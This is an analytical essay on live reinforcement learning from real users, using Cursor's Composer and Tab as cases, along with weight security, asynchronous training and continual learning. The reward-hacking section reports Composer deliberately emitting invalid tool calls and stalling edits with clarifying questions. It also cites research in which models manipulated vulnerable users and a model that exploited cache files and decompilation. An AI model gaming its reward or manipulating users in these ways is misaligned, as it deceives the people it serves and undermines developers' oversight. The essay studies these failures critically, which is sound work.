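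The measures are also close to what the training rewards. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, and a model trained to make edits that users keep should do better on a count of kept edits. The count can rise without the code improving, for example if the model avoids difficult edits. A kept edit may also contain a bug that nobody has found.

Finally, Cursor can't determine from this test whether live training was the best use of its chips. It would have to compare the resulting model with one that received the same amount of extra training in simulation.

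### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking is when a model learns to score well without doing what its developer wanted. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example that contained an invalid call. In a policy gradient, throwing out an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. On a task Composer would probably fail, a real attempt had a negative expected reward, so a broken call scored better. Each penalty for a failed attempt made attempts less likely and everything else, including broken calls, more likely. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on such tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and treating them as negative examples.

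In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Tab gains more by making a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. A quirk in Composer's reward kept editing from ever becoming the better choice, and uncorrected, it would have made the rate of editing fall steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilized.

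This behavior could also have improved the A/B results. A model that asks a question whenever an edit looks risky makes fewer bad edits, so a larger share of its edits persist. Cursor doesn't say whether it ran the test before or after the fix.

### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because a model can exploit a flaw at any step from collecting data to calculating the reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want working code and react badly when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

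This argument has some merit in programming, where people often run the code soon after they get it. But it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Cursor's cases it didn't. Cursor says it discovered the clarifying questions through a falling edit rate on its own monitoring charts. Any single question would have looked reasonable, and the user would probably have just answered it. Some faults also appear long after the feedback does, such as a security hole that goes unnoticed in an accepted edit for months.

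Experiments with chat models give more reason for doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained models partly to earn "Love" reactions from real users. The more aggressively trained candidate began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", which were common in messages that had received those reactions. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent in the baseline to 2.0 percent in the moderate candidate and 2.8 percent in the aggressive one. The researchers limited the habit by trying different strengths for the user signal, but considered the general problem unsolved.

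Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a worse failure with simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This would barely change an average over all users. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, and a programmer is better placed to judge code than a lonely person is to judge a conversation. Still, the result shows how a model could please nearly all its users while harming a few, without either group reporting a problem.

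Developers can also catch cheating in simulation, despite the contrast Cursor draws. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which Composer had to rebuild a feature deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found both with automated monitoring. Developers need that kind of monitoring whether they train in simulation or on live users, and live users can at best supplement it.

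### The limits of Cursor's evidence

Everything known about the performance of Tab's and Composer's live training comes from Cursor, which was promoting its products, or from its partners. An outside team, RLinf, tried to reproduce the method for Tab. Its paper, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), describes training a small code-completion model on one response per request, with a cap on the size of each update. The team had too few real users, so another language model judged the answers. The trained model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a model from the same family with more than twenty times as many weights. This result supports the algorithm but doesn't confirm Cursor's user figures.

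Composer is also an unusual case for security because anyone can download its base model. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). A thief would be after the results of Cursor's own training, which used the other three quarters.

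In principle, this makes Composer 2 an ideal candidate for isolating only the later training, because the usual objection, that the base model stays exposed, doesn't apply. But live training removes that advantage by sending each newly trained version straight to the servers. A frontier laboratory with a closed base model would have the same problem and would also have to protect the base.

### Later models and other developers

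It isn't clear how much Cursor still uses live training. In May 2026 it released Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi base, and the announcement covers simulated tasks and new training methods but doesn't mention real-time RL. SpaceX then acquired Cursor, and in July its AI division, SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with Cursor (the company's first release since the acquisition, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with agents. An AI company can use such data in an ordinary training run, without updating the served model every few hours.

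Cursor's announcements of the next two versions, *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7*, also describe reinforcement learning on prepared tasks and do not describe a live loop. Cursor said in July that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release more models of that size. By November 2026, the model menu on its home page (*AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*) listed Grok but not Composer, and Composer 3 does not seem to have come out.

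No frontier lab appears to have documented a loop like Cursor's for a general-purpose model. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in GPT-4o, but described it as one reward signal in a discrete update. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, claims that an earlier Grok model improved every week from real-world use. Without a technical account from the developer, this claim could refer to anything from live training to a weekly round of ordinary post-training. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way for models to learn after deployment, describes the dominant approach as offline, with developers deploying each model as a "static artifact".

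The closest documented case at a large AI company is Meta's work on the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of a model that started from Llama 3.1, another model with public weights. Meta deployed eight of them between July 2024 and April 2025, about one every five weeks, and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. Seven increased engagement, and the best raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8 percent and its depth by 19.4 percent.

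Meta also collected millions of interactions from each deployed model and used them to build the next one. But it relied mainly on the judgments of trained annotators, because it found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. It tried five such signals and kept two: whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. It used both only to select training examples. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning.

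## Machines that both train and serve

Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of fresh rollouts, so even a developer who never trains on live users has to serve a model to train it. In each training step, generators run the current weights to produce rollouts, much as production servers answer customers. Trainers then calculate new weights and send them to the generators, which hold copies of the model for the whole run.

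Generating rollouts usually takes longer than training on them. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the training system of the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes 50 to 80 percent of each step. Serving programs generate rollouts up to twelve times faster than general-purpose training programs, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), so developers use much the same software for rollouts as for serving customers. For example, *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, describes rollout servers that take requests through the same standard web interface as an ordinary inference engine.

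The generators may well hold the copies that are easiest to steal. A training program for a large model usually spreads the weights over a whole cluster, so each machine has only a slice. In an example from Zhipu AI, a generating copy of GLM-5 covers just eight machines. Generating copies are often smaller, too. Zhipu AI trained the earlier GLM-4.5 with 16-bit weights but rounded them to eight bits before each transfer to the generators, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025). A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), lists a system that generates with four-bit weights, which take a quarter of the space of 16-bit ones.

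### Three ways to arrange the machines

Developers can run both halves on the same chips, give each half its own pool of machines, or bring in the production servers.

| Arrangement | Machines with full weights | What travels | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chips | One cluster | Weights, from the training program to the serving program inside the cluster | Every training step |
| Separate pools | Trainers, generators and any storage between them | New weights to the generators; rollouts to the trainers | Weights every step or every few steps; rollouts all the time |
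| Production servers | Trainers, storage and the servers that answer users | New weights to the servers; rollouts or records of user sessions to the trainers | Every few minutes to every few hours |

With shared chips, the cluster generates a batch of rollouts, switches programs, and trains on the rollouts. Zhipu AI found that this worked better for general tasks and for reasoning in math and code. But every chip has to wait for the slowest rollout. In tests in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three quarters of the rollouts finished within 30 percent of the whole batch's time. *TIDE* (2026) reports that this waiting can waste up to 30 percent of GPU-hours.

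The waits get longer when the model works as an agent, because a task such as fixing a bug can involve long test runs. Zhipu AI used separate pools for such tasks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a way to share chips without waiting for the slowest rollout. In its experiments, this was about twice as fast as training that waits, and it needed fewer GPUs than separate pools. A developer who wants everything in one cluster can avoid much of the usual delay this way.

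With separate pools, training and generation can each use hardware that suits them. *RollArt* (2025) describes training on chips with the most computing power, generating on chips with fast memory, and running the simulated environments on ordinary processors, with standard networks connecting them. The generators send the trainers each rollout's text and the probability they gave to each token, which the trainers need to compute the importance ratio.

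Dzhulgakov of Fireworks told Sequoia Capital that two thirds of the GPUs conventionally go to generation. Cursor's Cassano argued that with efficient software, generation should need only a third as many GPUs as training, or a quarter of the total. By these figures, a plan that isolated only the trainers would leave between a quarter and two thirds of the GPUs outside, all of them holding weights.

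A training stage can also involve more than one model. The last stage of GLM-5's post-training was distillation, and the teachers were the final checkpoints of earlier stages. Those teachers ran on serving software while the student trained, so a list of the machines used in this stage would have to include the ones that held the teachers.

Developers can train on production servers to use spare capacity or to collect training data from their users. Gao and colleagues at HKUST and Alibaba used the spare capacity. They loaded the model in training onto the same GPUs as the served model and ran rollouts when customer traffic was low enough. When they replayed a day of recorded traffic on a small model, customers used only 18.9 percent of the computing capacity on average. Training with the spare capacity was 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than training on a fixed set of machines, and the servers still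 met their response-time targets for customers. They tested models with 8 and 32 billion weights, so the gain may differ for a frontier model. Customers' conversations don't enter the training data in this setup, but an unfinished model is loaded on machines that answer outside requests.

When user sessions serve as rollouts, as in Composer's five-hour loop, the production servers are the generators, and each one needs every new version. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation model that updates more often, learning from a live stream of user actions and sending new weights to its servers every ten minutes. Although Sona learns by prediction and distillation rather than reinforcement learning, it shows that a trainer can update production servers almost continuously. Other training processes read the same stream to update candidate versions, so several sets of weights are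 changing at once.

### Training on rollouts from older weights

In asynchronous training, the generators keep starting new rollouts while the trainers update the weights on finished ones. By the time a rollout reaches the trainers, the weights may have changed several times.

The number of updates in between is the rollout's staleness. If the trainers have reached version v and the rollout came from version w, its staleness is v − w. Developers usually set a limit K and require

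v − w ≤ K

Some staleness builds up while the model is still working on the task. The maximum is roughly the rollout time divided by the time between updates, rounded up. For Composer 2, a training step took between five and fifteen minutes. With ten-minute steps, a 45-minute session can be five versions old when it ends.

A finished rollout becomes more stale if it then waits in a queue. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures staleness from generation and from queueing separately, because a rule that rejects the stalest rollouts may mostly reject long ones, which tend to come from harder problems. Shortening the queue makes the data fresher without that side effect.

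Developers also have to decide what happens to unfinished rollouts when new weights arrive. Meituan lets each rollout finish on the weights it started with, so its generators hold several versions of the model at once. That adds copies to protect, though a thief who has one version gains little from a second made a few minutes apart. Other systems pause the generators in the middle of a rollout, load the new weights and carry on, so the later tokens come from a newer version than the earlier ones. The system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) works this way, and discards any rollout generated by too many versions.

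In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) tested mid-rollout switching by training a model with 7 billion weights on 17,000 math problems. The model reached the same average reward in about half the time needed by their version of conventional training, in which the model generates a large batch of rollouts and then goes through many updates before generating more. The comparison is partly an estimate, because they extrapolated the conventional system's speed from measurements on fewer machines.

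Their results on quality don't depend on that estimate. Conventional training learned equally well from each rollout with 8 or 16 updates per batch. With 32 updates it became slower and unstable, and with 64 it diverged, meaning that learning broke down. With mid-rollout switching, some tokens were about 50 updates old, yet training remained stable, probably because the later tokens in each rollout came from much more recent weights.

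To measure how much staleness hurts, Piché and colleagues used the effective sample size, which converts old rollouts into an equivalent number of fresh ones. If N rollouts have importance ratios r₁ to r_N, the batch is worth this fraction of a fresh batch of the same size:

(r₁ + … + r_N)² / (N × (r₁² + … + r_N²))

When every ratio is 1, the fraction is 1. If half the ratios are 0.5 and half are 1.5, the fraction is 0.8, so 1,000 old rollouts are worth 800 fresh ones. By this measure, the run with mid-rollout switching stayed about as fresh as the conventional run with 8 updates per batch.

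Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Meituan's method. On a model with 32 billion weights, the method processed up to 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training, in which each step waits for all its rollouts. They also compared limits of K = 1 and K = 3 over a hundred training steps. Both runs stayed close to the synchronous one, but the run with K = 3 improved somewhat more slowly. The test was short and measured reward during training, not performance on new problems. Meituan has used the method by default since 2025, including on a model of about 500 billion weights, and reports no loss of quality.

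According to the survey of rollout methods, speedups depend on the cluster as much as on the method, so other developers can't count on getting the same figures. Still, asynchronous training seems worth a little staleness. Dzhulgakov roughly guesses that it loses a few percent in learning but gains many times that by keeping the chips busy.

The staleness limit also sets a deadline for sending new weights. Suppose the trainers were behind an air gap and the generators were outside it. If a model tolerated a lag of 16 updates and each update took ten minutes, the generators would need new weights at least every 160 minutes until the run ended. A frontier model may tolerate a quite different lag than a small math model, but staff carrying sealed devices could hardly keep up with any limit in this range. In practice, trainers and generators have to be on the same side of the air gap.

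### How Cursor trained Composer 2

For Composer 2, Cursor used separate pools of machines that were very far apart. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes four services that can run and fail independently: training, inference, simulated coding environments and evaluation. All the training ran on one cluster. Fireworks, which serves models for other companies, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Cassano recalled using four clusters in total.

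Cursor spread the work across several clusters because one very large cluster is hard to find. Trainers exchange data constantly and need fast connections to each other. A generator can produce its rollouts without exchanging data with the others, so several small clusters work as well as one large one for generation. Cursor also borrowed GPUs that were serving Composer 1.5, the previous model, when few people were using it, so Composer 2 was on production hardware for part of the run.

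This arrangement requires moving a lot of data, because every step produced a new set of weights of about one terabyte. Gao and colleagues describe links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second as typical between data centers. At 10 gigabits per second, sending a terabyte takes more than thirteen minutes, which is longer than many of the training steps.

Cursor solved this by sending only the changes:

1. Each training process kept a copy of its previous upload and compared the new weights with it.
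2. It compressed the difference and uploaded it to a shared storage bucket on Amazon's S3 service.
3. Each inference cluster downloaded the differences and applied them in order, which reproduced the new weights exactly.
4. The inference servers paused for about 30 seconds to swap in the new weights, then continued their unfinished rollouts.

Copying the changes usually took less than a minute. The inference clusters didn't need a direct connection to the training cluster, because both used the bucket.

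The changes are small because of rounding. A common 16-bit format, BF16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, the numbers it can store are about 0.00012 apart. Piché and colleagues trained with a learning rate of 0.000001, at which a typical update changes a weight by about the same amount. A training program usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where the updates add up, but it can take about 60 updates in the same direction to change the rounded weight. Most of the rounded weights are therefore the same after a single step as before it, including more than 95 percent of those in the models that Gao and colleagues trained.

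The size of Cursor's transfers is uncertain. Dzhulgakov said a difference might be 20 times smaller than the full model, or about 50GB. The technical report gives "a handful of gigabytes", perhaps 200 times smaller than the full model. Outsiders can't check either figure because, as *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) points out, Cursor hasn't published the full details of its encoding. But the smaller figure is at least plausible, since SparseRL-Sync's own exact method reduces the data about a hundredfold, which would bring a terabyte down to 10GB.

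Even after compression, the traffic is still large by security standards. At 5GB each, ten updates would use up the 50GB that RAND would allow out of an isolated network in a month. Composer 2 could produce that many in under two hours.

The differences are also a good target for theft. They don't make up a model on their own, but a thief who has one full copy can use them to keep it up to date. Each inference cluster needed a full copy to start from, and Dzhulgakov also described storing full snapshots with the differences so that clusters could recover from failures. Someone listing the machines that run the model could easily leave out a storage bucket, because it doesn't train or serve anything.

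Evaluation put copies of the weights in still more places. To test a checkpoint during training, Cursor's software automatically assigned GPUs and copied the weights to them from another region. The machines that ran the coding environments didn't need the weights, because they just carried out the model's commands and returned the results.

### Which arrangements allow a list of machines

When the same chips both train and serve the model, the run needs only one cluster, storage for its checkpoints, and machines to test them. All of these can be in one building, so new weights never have to leave it during the run.

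Separate pools also let the developer list every machine that could receive the weights, as long as the pools are reserved for the run. The list has to include standby machines because the machines in use can change during a run. Cursor's software replaced faulty training machines while the run continued, and GLM-5's software dropped rollout servers that stopped responding. If all the listed machines are at one site, a single air gap can enclose them.

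Composer 2's pools would have been much harder to isolate. With Fireworks' help, Cursor could presumably have listed the machines that held the weights at any given hour. But the list would have covered two companies, at least two continents and a commercial storage service, and it would have changed whenever Cursor borrowed production GPUs. Machines that depend on public cloud storage to exchange weights cannot be air-gapped. To isolate such a run, Cursor would have had to move the generators to the training site and accept a smaller or more expensive cluster.

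A company can list its production servers too, but it can't air-gap them, because they have to answer users. If it only uses their spare capacity for training, it can run the final stage on reserved machines instead, though more slowly. If it trains on its users' sessions, it doesn't have that option, because disconnecting the servers that generate responses from outside networks would also cut off the training data.

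## Learning from deployment, in the weights or outside them

Without live training like Cursor's, what a model works out in a session is usually lost when the session ends. Researchers disagree about whether this has to change. If models can learn enough from a long prompt or a store of notes, developers can keep shipping finished checkpoints. Otherwise, the lessons have to go into the weights, and the last stage of training will depend on a steady supply of user data.

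### The dispute over learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, an AI podcast host, argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. They are currently betting on reinforcement learning in simulated environments, using millions of tasks whose results a program can check. Patel thinks the model also has to be able to attempt the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can work on identical copies of a codebase, but they can't all practice the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Developers can build clones of popular websites with a lot of labor, but they can't clone an election, a court case or the first years of a business.

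Patel says that for work like that, the useful information only turns up in deployment. It includes what customers are trying to do, how their organizations really work, and where the model tends to go wrong. He estimates that serving uses 30 to 50 percent of a laboratory's computing power, and almost none of that helps improve the model.

Patel also sets out the opposing view. Models already learn within a session from their context window, the text they can take into account at once, and they have improved at this as developers have done more reinforcement learning. People often say a new employee takes six months to become productive. If the window could hold a record of those six months, the model could learn the job with no change to its weights.

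A model's context window could plausibly hold six months of an employee's work. If an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work, or about 125 days, comes to 6.25 million tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold about 2 million, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The six-month total is about three times that, though recordings of screens and meetings would increase it.

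But a model may not make good use of everything that fits in its context. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that performance may degrade when a developer serves a model at longer contexts than it was trained on. Patel tentatively takes this as a sign that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones. He also argues that a model can't keep an ever-growing record of every user's sessions, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalize.

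The two sides are partly talking about different things. A long context might be enough to teach a model one job at one company, but it doesn't help the next customer unless someone moves the lesson out of that context. Patel most wants to keep the lessons that would help other customers. A note in a shared file could also carry those lessons, so his argument supports learning that outlasts the session more strongly than it supports changing the weights.

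### Predictions and the record so far

Patel had already called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Amodei was more optimistic, and said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

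Going by what laboratories have published, Douglas's prediction has not come true. Patel still described the problem as open in June 2026, and most of the weight-updating methods published that year used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. But outsiders can't check Amodei's evidence, and a laboratory with a good method might well keep it secret. The word "satisfying" is also loose enough that better memory and longer contexts could count.

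*When Memories Get Good* expects that kind of undramatic progress to make continual learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, though it notes that Kimi K2.5 still brought up stored notes where they didn't belong. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people think, and warns that this would cause problems for alignment research that assumes the weights are frozen.

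*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes Agent-2, a fictional model that never finishes training. Its developer updates the weights every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. The scenario is a forecast told as a story, so it is evidence only of what some informed people found plausible. Agent-2 would have no final checkpoint, but a model that trains mainly on its own output doesn't need live users, so its developer could in principle keep all of the training inside an isolated site.

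### The argument against frozen models

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that training a system, freezing it and retraining it later is the wrong approach for many uses of reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns systems that can't reach the best possible behavior with the capacity and time they have, but still receive a reward signal while in use. A checkers program can stop learning once it has solved the game, but a recommendation system has to keep learning because its suggestions change what people want, and the outside world and the company's goals change too.

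Their best example is Lyft, which in 2021 deployed an algorithm for matching drivers with riders that kept learning from the results of its own matches. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's researchers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the full launch, they tested it by alternating between the old and new policies.

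Lyft's algorithm and Cursor's Tab, another of the paper's examples, both learn from outcomes that are quick and easy to count. An agent that drafts a contract may get no clear feedback for months. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and restrict their claim to systems whose operators can trust the reward signal.

Behdin and colleagues advise companies to treat checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", to keep testing after deployment, and to have a fallback ready. This advice is hard to reconcile with a release gate. They consider the objection that a frozen model is safer because its developer can test it exhaustively, and reply that a frozen model gets worse as the world changes, until it fails or people have to step in.

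But scheduled retraining also deals with that decline, and the paper concedes that it is a legitimate way to adapt. The paper criticizes it because people decide when to retrain, whereas a system could work this out from its own experience. For a security team, that human control is the main advantage of scheduled retraining.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new data can damage what a model has already learned, because the same weights serve many purposes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago.

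Imagine a model with only two weights, u and v. The old task needs u + v = 2, and the new task needs u = 3. The model starts at u = 1 and v = 1, which is right for the old task. Training on the new task alone minimizes

(u − 3)²

This raises u to 3 and leaves v at 1, so u + v is now 4 and the model fails the old task. The values u = 3 and v = −1 would have worked for both tasks, but nothing in the new data pushed training toward them.

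The simplest remedy is to mix old data with the new. The penalty then becomes (u − 3)² + (u + v − 2)², which is zero at u = 3, v = −1. This works for real models too, but the developer has to keep training on old data whenever they add something new.

Another remedy is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might add two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, and use their product as the change to the original table. The added tables hold about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original. Removing these added weights, called an adapter, restores the old model exactly. The drawback is limited capacity. Transformer reports that LoRA handles small updates but not larger changes in skill.

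The source of the training text also matters. Training a model to imitate someone else's answers can require large changes to its weights, because it has to learn phrasings it would rarely use. Correcting the model's own answers usually requires smaller changes. On-policy data therefore seems to reduce forgetting, and it also helps point reinforcement learning updates in the right direction.

### Writing down lessons and training them in

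*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* presents a method from Microsoft Research for developers who can record what happened on a user's machine but can't run anything there themselves. The method needs no reward. It learns from whatever text came back after each action, such as an error message. One round has five steps:

1. The deployed model works on tasks, and the developer stores the trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of the model's actions and the text that came back after each one.
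2. The model reads the trajectories one at a time, along with the lessons it has written so far, and adds new lessons. It goes through this process ten times with different random choices, which produces ten lists.
3. The developer cuts a second set of trajectories at every point where the model had to respond. The model being trained, the student, writes a response from the history alone.
4. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the same history and response along with one of the lists of lessons. Training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's.
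5. The developer deploys the student and starts again.

If the student gives a possible next token probability p and the teacher gives it q, the penalty at that point in the response is

Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the possible tokens. Suppose the student gives "left" 80 percent and "right" 20 percent, while the teacher, having read the lessons, gives the reverse. The penalty is 0.8 × log 4 + 0.2 × log ¼, or about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. The student then behaves as if it had read the lessons, without needing them in its prompt.

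The third step makes the user's environment unnecessary. The student writes only one response, so the server doesn't need to determine what would have happened next.

The researchers tested the method on two text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a six-by-six grid. The models came from the Qwen3 family and had between 1.7 and 8 billion weights. The table gives the share of new maps that two of the models solved.

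| | Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Lessons in the prompt | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Lessons trained into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

The written lessons were essential. When the teacher was given raw trajectories instead, the trained model solved only 7.8 percent of the Sokoban maps. Lessons worked best when they came from the model's own play. On Frozen Lake, the smallest model reached 31.1 percent with its own lessons but 22.7 percent with a larger model's, perhaps because the larger model's strategies were too difficult for it.

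The researchers measured forgetting with IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, which is unrelated to the games. They compared their method, which trains the student on its own responses, with one that trains it to imitate the teacher's. The imitating student got steadily worse on IFEval, while the student trained on its own responses stayed close to its original score and also did better at the game.

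A model that still fails two-thirds of its games on a nine-square grid is far from learning a job. It also gets the result of every move in these games, which it wouldn't get from customers. But the way the method divides the work is promising for an isolation plan, because a developer could carry a batch of stored trajectories into an isolated site, run a round of training there, and bring out one checkpoint.

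### Learning from the user's next message

In a chat, the user's next message is often the most informative feedback on the model's answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) turns that message into a training signal by comparing how likely the model was to give its answer with how likely it would have been if it had already seen the message.

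Write x for the conversation so far, y for the model's answer and o for the user's next message. Each token yᵢ in the answer gets the score

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose the model first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6, but would have given it 0.06 after seeing the complaint. The comma's score is log(0.06/0.6), or about −2.3, and training makes the comma less likely in similar situations.

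The score serves the same purpose as the reward in Cursor's policy gradient, except that each token has its own score. Nobody has to rate the answer or write a better one. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly change, so the weights hardly change either.

For training data, the team used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They took 14,000 conversations from a subset that other researchers had selected for containing feedback, which gave about 50,000 examples. In a separate run, they used 14,000 conversations chosen at random. These are the scores for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights:

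| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were small, but they came from conversations that nobody had labeled for the purpose. With random conversations, most of the gain disappeared and the math and coding score fell slightly. A smaller Qwen3 model showed a sharper trade-off, rising from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but falling from 9.0 to 7.8 on math and coding.

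Fine-tuning the same small model directly on the logged answers gave far worse results. Its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1 to 51.2. Many of the logged answers were poor, and more than half of the conversations contained some sign of dissatisfaction. Ordinary fine-tuning makes every answer it trains on more likely, including the bad ones, which self-distillation can make less likely.

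These conversations were off-policy because other models had written the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't have the original token probabilities, so they couldn't correct for this with importance ratios. They used a biased update instead, which still helped.

They also tried a live version, which updates the model during the conversation, with another model playing the user. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, judges preferred the trained model to the original more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

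To test for forgetting, the team introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions each, and the model kept the earlier ones. The test was fairly gentle, because the preferences were compatible and Claude Haiku 4.5 both played the user and judged the results. The method limits forgetting mainly by training the model toward how it would behave after seeing one more message, which is rarely far from how it already behaves. This does not protect against users who deliberately steer the model toward harmful behavior.

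### Sorting feedback before training on it

A single message can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose a model gives a user an explanation with a mistake in it. In one reply, the user might correct the mistake, ask for an analogy from cooking, and request a poem. The correction should affect how the model answers everyone. The analogy suits this case and perhaps a few others. The request for a poem has nothing to do with the explanation.

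In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split each message into parts and sort them before training. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a "Spec" if only some valid answers do. Anything else is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it. When an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model sorted feedback from real conversations, 19.4 percent of the parts were Fixes, 42.9 percent were Specs and 37.7 percent were Null. Training on whole messages may therefore turn many one-off preferences into general habits.

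The training leaves the original model frozen and adds two LoRA adapters. The first, called the Generalist, learns from Fixes. Its penalty has two parts:

(distance from the model that has seen the Fixes) + λ × (distance from the original model)

The second part guards against forgetting by pulling the Generalist back toward its old behavior, with strength λ. The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer and either approves the answer or suggests a revision. In every test, it changed fewer than a fifth of the answers.

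On new tasks from MemoryBench, a test that uses simulated feedback, selective updating raised the Qwen3 model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole messages raised it only to 49.6. For a 14-billion-weight model from Mistral, selective updating raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while self-distillation on whole messages lowered it to 48.7.

Training on real conversations also improved instruction following and answer quality and left knowledge almost unchanged. But Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in only 50.4 percent of the real tasks, compared with 97.0 percent of the simulated ones. Results with simulated users, including those on changing preferences, therefore probably overstate what a developer would gain from its own customers' feedback.

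### Keeping the weights fixed and adding memory

An agent can also learn by keeping notes. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) gives agents with fixed weights a shared memory of short written rules. After each task, the agent writes a rule for that kind of situation. Agents that later face a similar case can search for it.

The test used 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent had to find the bank's policies in about 700 documents and make the right changes to a database, which a program then checked. Each agent attempted every task four times. Some agents had a memory, which started empty and filled up as they worked.

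Tablan and colleagues compared telling the agent only whether it had succeeded with also giving it the correct sequence of actions after each failure. They then froze the stores built with corrections and let each model read the other model's store.

| Model | Memory | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure only | 10.3% | 16 |
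| Mistral Large | Corrections as well | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Store built by Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
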